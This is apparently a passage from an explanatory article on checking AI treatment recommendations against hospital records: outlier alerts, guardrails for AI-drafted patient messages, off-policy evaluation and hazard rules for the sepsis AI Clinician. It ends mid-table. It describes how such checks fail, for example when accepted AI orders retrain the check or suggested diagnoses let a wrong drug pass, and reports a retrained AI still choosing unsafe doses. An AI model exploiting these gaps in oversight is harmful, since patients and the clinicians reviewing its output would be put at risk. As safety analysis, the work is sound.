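Working systems usually train a statistical model on all past patients instead of looking for exact matches. The model can learn from people who resemble the woman in some respects but not others. But it returns a single probability, so a pharmacist who sees "3%" can't tell whether it is based on hundreds of comparable patients or almost none.

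A low probability can also mean that doctors have many good options. If they divided their patients evenly among 25 suitable antibiotic regimens, each would have a probability of 4%, and a 5% threshold would flag them all. It helps to compare the recommended treatment with the most common alternative. If 360 of the 400 patients with weak kidneys received enoxaparin once daily, doctors chose that regimen 45 times as often as the one the AI proposed.

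### Heart surgery patients in Pittsburgh

Hauskrecht and colleagues tested the method on the records of 4,486 patients who had undergone heart surgery at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They trained their models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and looked for outliers in those from 2005 and 2006. At 8 a.m. on each day of a patient's stay, the software summarised the record so far, including the latest platelet count and how steeply it was falling. Separate models for 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs then estimated how likely doctors were to order each one in the next 24 hours. The researchers discarded the models that predicted doctors' choices poorly, leaving 57% to 68% of the models, depending on the type of alert.

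Alerts also had to persist, so the software scored each action against the patient's condition before the action and again the next morning, then used the lower score. An action that scored 0.95 on Tuesday and 0.40 on Wednesday therefore counted as 0.40.

Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts on 100 patients, with three reviewing each alert. At least two of the three judged the alert useful in 121 cases (55%).

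| Type of alert | Reviewed | Useful | Useful among the strongest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 101 | 66% | 73% of 70 |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% | 53% of 19 |
| Drug not given | 55 | 40% | 50% of 10 |

The method did best at finding missing laboratory tests. This is encouraging because rules and claim checks need a list of what should be there to find an omission, and past practice provides one. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010), an earlier report on the project, gives the example of a patient on heparin whose platelet count is low and falling. Doctors would normally order a test for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, so it is an outlier if they haven't ordered one.

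The share of alerts that were useful rose with the score, from 25% in the lowest band to 66% in the highest. The earlier report gave 19% and 72% for what appear to be the same 222 alerts. Between the two reports, the researchers changed how they converted the models' output into probabilities, which probably moved alerts between bands. In either version, the score was only a rough guide to usefulness. A randomly chosen useful alert scored higher than a randomly chosen useless one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

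The 55% is probably higher than a hospital would see if it showed doctors every alert, because the researchers chose more of the high-scoring ones. The physicians also disagreed a good deal, with kappa between pairs of reviewers ranging from 0.18 to 0.60, so another panel might well have reached a different figure.

In one false alarm, the system advised continuing heparin in a patient two days after surgery, which was normal practice. But the patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre, which was recorded only in the progress notes. If an AI had recommended heparin for this patient, the same models would have passed the recommendation as normal.

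### Doses outside the usual range

Other systems compare the size of a dose with past doses. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, built a model for each of 21 oral drugs at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan. Each model used the patient's age, weight and daily dose, drew a boundary around the great majority of past prescriptions and flagged anything outside it. The models flagged 27 of 31 dosing errors that the hospital's pharmacists had caught in 2019, such as 10,000 mg of aspirin a day for an 81-year-old. They missed four, including a 13-year-old's prescription for furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, at a fiftieth of the minimum dose for that age. Small children take very low doses of furosemide, which may explain why the model did not flag this one.

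In a separate test where half the prescriptions contained artificial errors, 98.6% of overdose flags were correct. The published figures imply that the models flagged about 1.4% of normal prescriptions. In the hospital's records, pharmacists had found dosing errors in 0.01% to 0.44% of prescriptions, depending on the drug. Even at the highest of those error rates, only about one flag in five would be correct.

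The models also needed plenty of data, and the researchers included only drugs with more than 1,000 past prescriptions. None of the models used kidney function, so a similar model for enoxaparin would not flag the woman's order.

### MedAware in Israel and Boston

MedAware, a commercial Israeli product, has had more testing in hospitals. It learns from past records which drugs and doses are likely for which patients, and flags the unlikely ones. Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, ran it for 16 months on one medical ward at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, alongside the hospital's older rule-based alerts. Nagata and colleagues report 78,017 prescriptions and 282 alerts over that period, or about four alerts a week. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a change in later orders.

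The system raised 60% of its alerts after the drug had been dispensed, because the patient's condition had since changed. A single check before the doctor saw a recommendation would raise none of these. The 85% figure covers alerts raised before and after dispensing, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a check on new orders alone.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) compares MedAware with the older alerts at Sheba. MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts, but they were five times as clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes. If the last figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, the old rules still led to roughly twelve times as many prescription changes in total, though with far more interruptions. A hospital that replaced its rules with an outlier check would lose many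 of those corrections, so running both makes more sense.

*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (Rozenblum et al., 2020) applied MedAware to five years of outpatient records from two academic medical centres in Boston. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the centres' existing system would not have raised. In a random sample of 300 alerts, the structured data in the record supported 92%, and reviewers judged 79.7% clinically valid.

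An earlier version performed less well. Schiff and colleagues reviewed 300 of 15,693 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports that three quarters of the reviewed alerts were valid and three quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful, so about 56% of the reviewed alerts were useful.

None of these percentages shows how many errors the system missed. To find that out at Sheba, someone would have had to review a sample of the 77,735 prescriptions that raised no alert. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that methods that look for outliers often had a precision above 75%, but that researchers had not systematically measured recall, the share of errors a method catches.

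### MedGuard and missing diagnoses

MedGuard, from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, uses 1.3 billion prescriptions from Taiwan's national health insurance to work out which drugs go with which diagnoses. When a doctor prescribes a drug that does not fit any of the patient's recorded diagnoses or other medicines, the system flags the prescription and suggests a diagnosis that would explain it. This is a different product from the language models of the same name that look for unsafe answers.

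In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report on a year of outpatient use of MedGuard by 44 physicians at a hospital in Taichung. MedGuard reviewed about 438,600 prescriptions and flagged 2.28% of them. Physicians accepted a suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. The monthly acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% over the year as more doctors and departments joined.

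A physician could accept an alert by adding the suggested diagnosis and leaving the drug unchanged, so acceptance does not necessarily mean that an error was corrected. Liu and colleagues do not separate these acceptances from changed prescriptions. They cite a study of an earlier version of the system in which physicians accepted 48.88% of alerts and changed the prescription in 28.08% of those they accepted, or about one in seven of all alerts.

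Many of the rejected alerts concerned ordinary treatment. Rheumatologists prescribe omeprazole with steroids to protect the stomach, but MedGuard suggested that these patients had reflux or ulcers, and the rheumatologists accepted none of its suggestions. Aspirin, which neurologists often give to prevent strokes and heart attacks, was the most frequently flagged drug, with an acceptance rate of 30%. These common uses rarely appear in the data because doctors don't record "prevention" as a diagnosis. In ophthalmology, where the link between drug and diagnosis is usually simple, the acceptance rate was 96.59%.

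MedGuard's suggested diagnoses would be risky in a check on an AI. If the AI proposed a drug for a disease the patient doesn't have, the check would flag the mismatch but also suggest a diagnosis that makes the drug look appropriate, which a hurried doctor could add with one click. The wrong drug would then pass the check, and the record would contain a false diagnosis. For AI outputs, the flag should therefore include a blank field for the reason the patient needs the drug, with no suggested answer.

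### From clinicians' orders to AI outputs

All of these systems checked clinicians' orders, so their results apply to AI outputs only if an AI's mistakes also look unusual against past practice. When a doctor clicks the wrong line of a menu, the order often makes no sense for the patient and so stands out. An AI that has learned from the same hospital's records will tend to recommend whatever doctors usually do. Its typical mistake would be to recommend the usual treatment for a patient who needs something else, as with the heart patient who was bleeding, and a check built from those records would not flag it.

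The share of useful flags also depends on how often the AI departs from local practice for good reasons. At Sheba, roughly 226 of the 282 alerts (80%) were useful. Suppose an AI made 78,017 recommendations with the same number of detectable errors, and another 1% of its recommendations were sound but unusual locally, perhaps because it followed newer guidelines than the doctors did. The check would raise about 780 more false alarms, and the useful share would fall to about 21%.

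The Pittsburgh system could wait until the next morning to test whether an action still looked odd, which may have removed some false alarms. A check on an AI's recommendation has to be finished before anyone acts on it, so it can't use this delay.

The reference can also change once the AI is in use. When doctors accept its recommendations, the resulting orders enter the record, and the next version of the check is trained on them. If the AI proposes twice-daily enoxaparin for 50 patients with weak kidneys and busy doctors sign 40 of the orders, the 8 cases among 400 become 48 among 450, or nearly 11%. A check with a 5% threshold would then stop flagging the error. To prevent this, the hospital can mark every order that began as an AI recommendation and exclude those orders when it retrains the check.

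### AI drafts compared with past replies

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked AI outputs against past practice in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. At Stanford Health Care, a language model drafts replies to messages that patients send to their doctors. The researchers built a check that retrieves from an archive up to five similar messages to the same physician, along with the clinicians' replies. Another language model is given these examples, the new message and the draft, and checks the draft for errors. If it detects any, it assigns one or more of 59 error codes, such as an incomplete answer or a missed need for urgent care.

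Five examples are too few to estimate a probability, so the check doesn't use one. The examples show the model what a normal reply looks like. To measure how much they helped, the researchers ran the same check without them, and a physician independently coded the errors in 100 drafts.

| | Without past exchanges | With up to five past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Error codes match the physician's exactly | 33% of drafts | 50% of drafts |
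| Precision of the codes | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| Recall of the codes | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| F1 score | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| Drafts flagged, of 100 | 43 | 36 |

The past exchanges helped the model identify specific errors. Its correct codes rose from 30 to 59, and its false codes fell from 102 to 75. The 50% agreement rate is less impressive than it seems, because the physician found no error in 43 of the drafts. A check that never flagged anything would have matched the physician on all 43, more often than the version without past exchanges did.

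The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the full check flagged 36, so the check missed at least 21 of the 57 even if every flag was correct. It would probably miss a larger share in everyday use, because the researchers drew half of the sample from drafts that an automated check had flagged, while the full check flagged only about a fifth of the 1,570 drafts in the larger evaluation.

The errors the model missed were often breaches of local workflow, such as handling a particular kind of request through the wrong route. Clinicians know these routines but may never have written them down. Past replies sometimes showed the right routine, and the model still failed to apply it. It also often called clear drafts ambiguous. It flagged twice as many drafts for poor communication as the physician did (32 against 16), but fewer for faulty clinical reasoning (36 against 54).

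Only one physician coded the drafts, so the results partly reflect one person's standards. The test may also have been too easy. The archive held every message thread in the cleaned dataset, including those the test messages came from, and the researchers don't mention excluding the test messages from the search. If those messages remained, the check could have retrieved the clinician's actual reply.

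### When common practice is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that frequency is a poor measure of quality, because doctors can share a bad habit. If they had overlooked the enoxaparin label for years, 140 of the 400 patients with weak kidneys might have received the twice-daily dose. The estimated probability would be 35%, and the check would pass the AI's order for that dose. It would also pass an order for the correct once-daily dose, so it would not distinguish the right dose from the wrong one.

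A better treatment can also be rare. Just after a hospital adopts a new protocol, its records are still of patients treated under the old one, so an AI that correctly follows the new protocol would trigger a flag for almost every patient. Hauskrecht and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Some of their false alarms were for less common but acceptable ways to monitor or treat a patient. They also excluded drugs and tests used in fewer than 20 patients, so their system could not have judged a completely new drug.

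Defenders of the method can reply that an unusual recommendation should be held for review rather than rejected. Hauskrecht and colleagues claimed only that enough unusual actions would be mistakes to justify an alert. A pharmacist can approve a rare treatment in a minute if the reason for it is clear. The flag should give her the figures she needs, for example "8 of 400 similar patients received this dose; 360 received it once daily". An anomaly score of 0.98 alone is much less useful to her, and blocking the order would decide the patient's care based only on how often similar patients received the treatment.

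Having a pharmacist review flagged recommendations works well for rare treatments, but it doesn't catch common mistakes, because the check doesn't flag them. Patients with rare diseases or unusual combinations of illnesses will also wait for review more often than others, even when the AI's recommendation is right. And if reviewers are tired, the easiest response to a flag is to choose the treatment most patients received.

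Written rules can correct some of these faults. If the current protocol supports an action, the hospital can let that override the outlier flag, so that a new treatment isn't flagged just because few patients in the records received it. But an order that breaks a dose rule needs review however often doctors have written it before, and a frequent breach may itself be worth investigating.

Where no rule exists, the hospital can limit the comparison to recent patients. This excludes outdated practice but leaves less data. If the 400 patients with weak kidneys came from five years of records, the last six months would contain about 40, and the interval around a share of 2.5% would again extend to 13%. Even with recent records, the hospital needs data on how the patients fared to tell whether the usual treatment worked.

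## Comparing a recommendation with how similar patients fared

Hospital records also show what happened after treatment, so software can compare past patients who received the recommended treatment with similar patients who did not. Of the 400 invented patients with weak kidneys and a clot like the 78-year-old woman's, 360 received enoxaparin once daily and 8 received it twice daily, as the AI proposes. Suppose that 18 of the 360 had a serious bleed (5%), as did one of the 8 (12.5%). The twice-daily dose looks worse, which agrees with the label, but the 95% confidence interval for its bleeding rate runs from 0.3% to 53%. The comparison can't settle whether the twice-daily dose causes more bleeding, because doctors at this hospital nearly always followed the label and so very few patients received that dose.

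Those eight patients may also be unusual. If a specialist chose the higher dose for them and tracked its effect with blood tests, their bleeding rate is a poor guide to the risk for a patient on an ordinary ward.

A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment she received. If she bled on the twice-daily dose, the record can't show whether she would have bled on the lower one. The software has to estimate this from other patients, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely they resemble her.

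### Confounding

Confounding is the distortion that arises when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. Suppose an AI recommends one treatment for every patient with a particular infection, and the hospital has records of 1,000 such patients.

| | Treated | Survived | Not treated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 400 | 360 (90%) | 400 | 368 (92%) |
| Severe cases | 20 | 10 (50%) | 180 | 99 (55%) |
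| All | 420 | 370 (88%) | 580 | 467 (81%) |

Among both the mild and the severe cases, the treated patients did slightly worse than the others. Overall, however, 88% of the treated patients survived, compared with 81% of the others. Doctors had treated half of the mild cases and only a tenth of the severe ones, so most of the treated patients had a good chance of surviving anyway. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and a check that used only the totals in the bottom row would approve the recommendation.

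In intensive care, a simple comparison is often biased in the opposite direction and can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*.

Separating mild from severe cases corrects the comparison only if the record shows who was severely ill. A doctor may withhold a treatment because the patient looks frail, but not record the frailty. Frailty then affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, but the software can't adjust for it. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can prove that the data include every confounder, so clinicians who know the disease have to judge whether something important is missing.

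### Matched cohorts on request

Matching reduces confounding by pairing each treated patient with an untreated one who was similar beforehand. *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (Longhurst, Harrington and Shah, 2014) proposed giving doctors quick access to such comparisons through a button in the record system. A doctor with a difficult case would press it to see how similar patients had fared. Stanford Medicine's *On the button* describes the result as no substitute for a clinical trial, but better than a doctor's memory of one or two similar patients.

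Stanford tested a version that relied on people. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a consultation service staffed by medical and data experts. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes the service's first 100 requests, which came from 53 users. A doctor emailed a question, and a clinician on the team helped specify the patients, treatment, alternative, outcome and time frame. A data specialist then searched the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients or one of two insurance databases, the larger of which covered 124 million people.

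For treatment comparisons, the team matched patients in two ways. The simpler way used age, sex, length of record and the year they entered the study. The other used a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient would receive the treatment, given the earlier diagnoses, procedures and drugs in their record. If two patients have the same score and only one received the treatment, the difference in their outcomes is less likely to be due to their recorded histories, though unrecorded frailty can still distort it.

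In one case, a patient with melanoma had a herpes flare-up after treatment with nivolumab, then a fairly new cancer drug. The team found 587 similar patients, and those who had taken drugs in the same class had no more flare-ups than those on other cancer drugs.

The team completed 83 of the 100 requests, 35 of which compared treatments. Ten of the 83 led the doctor to plan a change in the care of a current or future patient, and 27 led to no clear action. The median answer took five days, and Callahan and colleagues estimate that each answer cost about $550. Five days is too slow for an order that a doctor has to sign tonight. A hospital could request comparisons in advance for the treatments its AI recommends most often, and store the answers. It would need its own records or another hospital's for the enoxaparin question, because insurance claims don't include creatinine results.

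Callahan and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had classified as unrelated. It wrongly found an effect in 27 of 137 pairs from one list (20%) and 7 of 42 from another (17%). Chance alone should produce errors in about 5% of pairs at the threshold they used, so most of these errors probably came from confounding that the matching had not removed. A check built on such comparisons could often flag a sound recommendation because an equally good alternative appeared better.

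When the team repeated its comparisons in a second database, the results agreed for 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) with one of the insurance databases and 39 of 53 (74%) with the other. Callahan and colleagues note that randomised trials agree with each other about as often. But agreement between databases is weaker evidence than agreement between trials, because every database will contain the same distortion if doctors everywhere reserve a treatment for healthier patients.

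Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians* describes Atropos Health, a company that grew out of the Stanford project. The company's *Green Button* page advertises answers within 48 hours and more than 10,000 completed studies. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether patients benefited. The academic paper *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions* proposes a similar service and discusses treatment "clashes", in which a patient has both a reason to receive a drug and a reason to avoid it.

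### Off-policy evaluation

A matched cohort compares treatments for one kind of patient. Before a hospital uses an AI that recommends treatments for many kinds of patients, it also needs to know how patients would fare overall if doctors followed the AI's recommendations. In this field, a policy is a way of choosing treatments, whether by an AI or by doctors. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy from the records of patients treated under another.

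The most common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment the AI would have chosen more often than the doctors did. With *N* patients,

estimated result = (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ) / *N*,

where *R* is a patient's outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. For a single decision, the patient's weight is

*w* = P(AI chooses the treatment received) / P(doctors choose the treatment received),

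with both probabilities calculated for patients in the same condition.

In the invented example, the AI recommends treatment for everyone. The 580 untreated patients therefore get a weight of zero. Doctors treated half of the mild cases, so each treated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. They treated a tenth of the severe cases, so each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The 400 treated mild patients now represent all 800 mild cases, and the 20 treated severe patients represent all 200 severe ones. The estimate is

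(2 × 360 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 82%.

The raw survival rate among treated patients was 88%. Under the doctors' actual choices, 83.7% of patients survived (837 of 1,000), so the weighted estimate gives no sign that treating everyone would help.

It is also less precise than the number of records suggests. Each treated severe patient represents ten people, so one more death among those 20 would lower the estimate by a full percentage point. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

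(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (400 × 2² + 20 × 10²) ≈ 278.

The estimate is roughly as precise as one from 278 patients with equal weights. Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of patients whose weight isn't zero, which would be 420 here. A hospital comparing two reports therefore has to check which measure each uses.

### Several decisions in a row

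Many treatments involve a new decision every few hours or days. The method then multiplies the weights for all of a patient's decisions. If the AI always makes one fixed choice, a single disagreement between the doctor and the AI reduces the product to zero. Suppose doctors decide each day whether to give the treatment in the example, independently and with the same probabilities as before, and the patients' conditions don't change. The table shows how many patients, on average, would receive the treatment every day.

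| Length of treatment | Mild cases treated every day | Weight of each | Severe cases treated every day | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 days | 200 | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 days | 100 | 8 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

After two days, the effective sample size is about 43. After three, most hospitals with 1,000 such patients would have no severe cases left to count. If 90% of the remaining mild patients survived, the formula would give 72%, because it divides by all 1,000 patients. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead and would give 90%, because it averages over the mild patients only. Neither number is the survival rate the hospital would see if it treated everyone.

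Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in records of patients with sepsis, an infection that makes organs fail. They trained a system to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour interval. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received the system's choice in every interval. These patients had stayed an average of 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

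The basic formula produced estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One of the more stable variants ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all the others. Only patients who had received neither drug counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues recommend examining the weights before trusting any result. They also recommend evaluating policies that offer several options, because more past patients will then have received a treatment the policy allows.

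### The AI Clinician for sepsis

The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to learn treatment from outcomes. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that lead to the highest total reward over time (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Doctors don't agree on how much fluid and vasopressor a patient with sepsis needs, so no dose rule can determine the right amount.

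Komorowski and colleagues sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their software used the MIMIC-III records to estimate how patients moved from one state to another after each combination. The researchers scored the results from −100 to +100 according to survival at 90 days. The software then worked backwards to find the combination with the highest expected score in each state.

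Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. In a second, larger set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's recommendations. This is not strong evidence for the system, because Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern with policies that made no sense. In their sepsis data, patients whose doses were closest to the learned policy's recommendations had the lowest mortality, but a random policy and one that never gave treatment showed similar patterns. Very ill patients receive large doses and often die, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will match the doctors best in patients who were less ill. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both the AI Clinician paper and the critique.

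Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the recommended treatments depend on how patients are sorted into states. When they repeated the sorting with 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first policy only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement was 14%. If a small technical choice can change most of the recommended doses, a policy's good average score is weak support for any particular dose.

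### The 2019 dispute

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They also showed the doses their version of the system suggested for a patient whose blood pressure had stayed dangerously low for hours. They questioned the four-hour steps and argued that the system should also be rewarded for keeping blood pressure up in the short term. The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

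Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scored well because the scoring method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this bias, since the system recommended more vasopressors than the doctors had given. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so its behaviour couldn't show what the original would do. On short-term rewards, they cited trials in which better blood pressure or urine output did not lead to better survival. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse.

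The reply is persuasive about the single patient and the different model, but less so about the scoring. By its own account, the method can rank a clearly bad policy above the doctors when the matching patients are unusual. The AI Clinician recommended more drugs, but that doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. The scoring weights would help show whether they were, but the reply doesn't include them.

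The paper does report how often doctors had chosen the treatments the system recommends. In 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, they had chosen the recommended combination 5% of the time or less, so an outlier check with a 5% threshold would flag the recommendation. Simulated patients treated as the doctors had treated them died at almost exactly the recorded rate (22.47% against 22.5%). This shows that the model reproduces average care, but not that it can predict the results of doses doctors seldom gave.

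Both sides agreed that safety was the priority. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was far from ready to recommend doses for patients and needed testing on current patients before any clinical use.

### Four hazard rules

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the same researchers, later tested the system's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four unsafe combinations of condition and dose, then checked for them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

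| Patient's condition | Unsafe action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Blood pressure 75 or above, more than 10 litres of surplus fluid, central venous pressure 15 or above | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

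Doctors took at least one of these actions at 21,489 points (2.2% of the total). The original AI Clinician recommended at least one at 20,079 points (2.0%). Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 for each unsafe action, and the new version recommended at least one at 18,929 points (1.9%).

These percentages look small partly because most patients met none of the four conditions most of the time. At most 158,028 decision points met at least one, so the original system chose an unsafe action in at least 12.7% of the cases where it could have, and the retrained system did so in at least 12.0%.

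The comparison with doctors is also uncertain. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have had good reasons that aren't in the data. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. For the third hazard, the difference between the original system and the doctors could have been due to chance.

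A penalty in training only lowers an action's score, so the system will still choose the action if the expected gain in survival outweighs the 30-point penalty. A separate check with the same four rules would flag all 18,929 remaining choices. In a unit with 20 similar patients and a decision every four hours, the original system would trigger about two or three flags a day, which an intensive care doctor could review. Exceptions to the rules, such as brain injury, are a reason to hold a flagged recommendation for review instead of blocking it.

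Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original system at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors at 0. The first two figures are based on different reward functions. Only the retrained system's function subtracts penalties for unsafe actions, so its value would tend to be lower even if the same number of patients survived. The difference between 99.5 and 90 therefore doesn't measure how many more patients would die because of the safety changes. The absolute values are also suspect. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient lived, which better doses of fluid and vasopressor could hardly achieve.

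### Recommendations with too little data behind them

A system that learns from outcomes can make its worst errors where it has the fewest examples. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The software had almost no examples of very sick patients who received minimal treatment, so it had no bad outcomes to count against that option and rated it above aggressive treatment.

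The opposite error is also possible. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Ji and colleagues, who found that the AI Clinician's model recommended implausibly aggressive treatment. Satija and colleagues trained a similar system on MIMIC-III. In 722 of its 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. A version trained only on survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, including a large dose in 295.

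A simple remedy is to delete rare treatments from the training data, as the AI Clinician's developers did, but the cut-off is hard to choose. When Satija and colleagues removed every combination of state and treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times, the estimated survival score fell to 11, compared with 66 for the doctors, so some of the deleted treatments had evidently been useful. The researchers instead kept the rare treatments and subtracted points for using them. Their main experiment penalised combinations seen fewer than ten times, and one version recommended vasopressors in only 93 of the 722 states.

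Restricting each dose separately may not be enough, because a series of ordinary doses can bring a patient into a condition that no past patient was in, where the software's predictions are guesses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OGSRL, which limits both the doses and the conditions they lead to. It first learns a boundary around the combinations of condition and dose that are well represented in the records. During training, every predicted step outside the boundary counts toward a total, and the system may only use policies whose expected total stays below a limit. Further limits discourage treatment that would let oxygen saturation fall below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour.

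In a test on 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis, one version almost never agreed with the doctors without the boundary, but with it, agreement rose to 55%. The mathematical guarantees apply to policies and depend on assumptions about the data, so individual recommendations may still fall outside the boundary. Yan and colleagues also proved the guarantees for one kind of boundary but used a different, more practical kind in the experiments.

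Yan and colleagues report that OGSRL cuts mortality by 78%, from 6.3% to 1.4%. Both rates are model estimates, and no patient was treated using the system. The 6.3% estimate for standard care is surprisingly low, since about 21% of patients died in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis cohort, which came from the same database. Yan and colleagues may have counted deaths differently, but the 78% reduction still shouldn't be read as a forecast of results on a ward.

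A hospital can apply the same idea to a single recommendation from any AI. Before comparing outcomes, the check counts how many past patients in a similar condition received the recommended treatment. If there are too few, it reports that the outcome is unknown. For the woman with the clot, it would find eight patients on the twice-daily dose and give the pharmacist that number without a survival or bleeding estimate. An outlier check would treat so few cases as a sign of a possible error, but here they only limit what the hospital can conclude. Having enough cases doesn't remove confounding. In the invented infection example, the 420 treated patients were enough for a comparison, but the raw comparison was still wrong.

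### Evidence beyond past records

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out six stages of evidence that a system should pass through. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the AI Clinician.

| Stage | Question | AI Clinician, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the software's task match the clinical decision? | Dispute over four-hour steps and short-term rewards |
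| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Doctors seldom chose the recommended doses in 237 of 750 states |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Higher estimated value than the doctors |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold up under plausible changes and worst cases? | Four hazard rules, with some unsafe choices remaining |
| Prospective study | Does it help when clinicians use it? | Not part of the evaluations above |
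| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Not part of the evaluations above |

Zhao concludes that the field has many policies but little evidence from actual use, and that intensive care studies commonly train systems on only one or two databases. The paper is a narrative review of selected work, mostly up to 2025, so it can't show what share of systems has reached each stage. Its conclusion fits the sepsis studies described here, none of which treated a patient according to the system's advice.

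Zhao asks researchers to report at least two kinds of off-policy estimate where feasible, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions for which the records contain too few examples. A hospital can ask a vendor for the same figures. Zhao also argues that a large penalty is not enough for treatments that are strictly off limits. The 18,929 unsafe choices left after retraining are an example.

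Even a careful estimate from past records assumes that doctors will follow the policy. In practice they will accept some recommendations, change others and ignore the rest, so patients will receive a mixture of the AI's choices and the doctors'. Records from before the AI was introduced contain no examples of this mixture. A simulation study with intensive care doctors has looked at how they respond to unsafe recommendations.

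## Testing predicted risks against recorded event rates, and withholding uncertain ones

A hospital can check a predicted risk against past outcomes more directly than it can check a treatment, because it only has to count how many patients had the event. If the count shows that predicted risks are generally too high or too low, software can correct each new one before a doctor sees it. Software can also withhold a predicted risk when the patient's data give no sound basis for it.

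### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. Suppose the hospital treating the 78-year-old woman has an AI that predicts the risk of a serious bleed within 30 days for patients on drugs like enoxaparin. To test it, the hospital takes 4,000 past patients, groups them by predicted risk and counts the serious bleeds in each group. The numbers in this example are invented.

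| Predicted risk | Patients | Bleeds predicted | Bleeds recorded | Recorded rate | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
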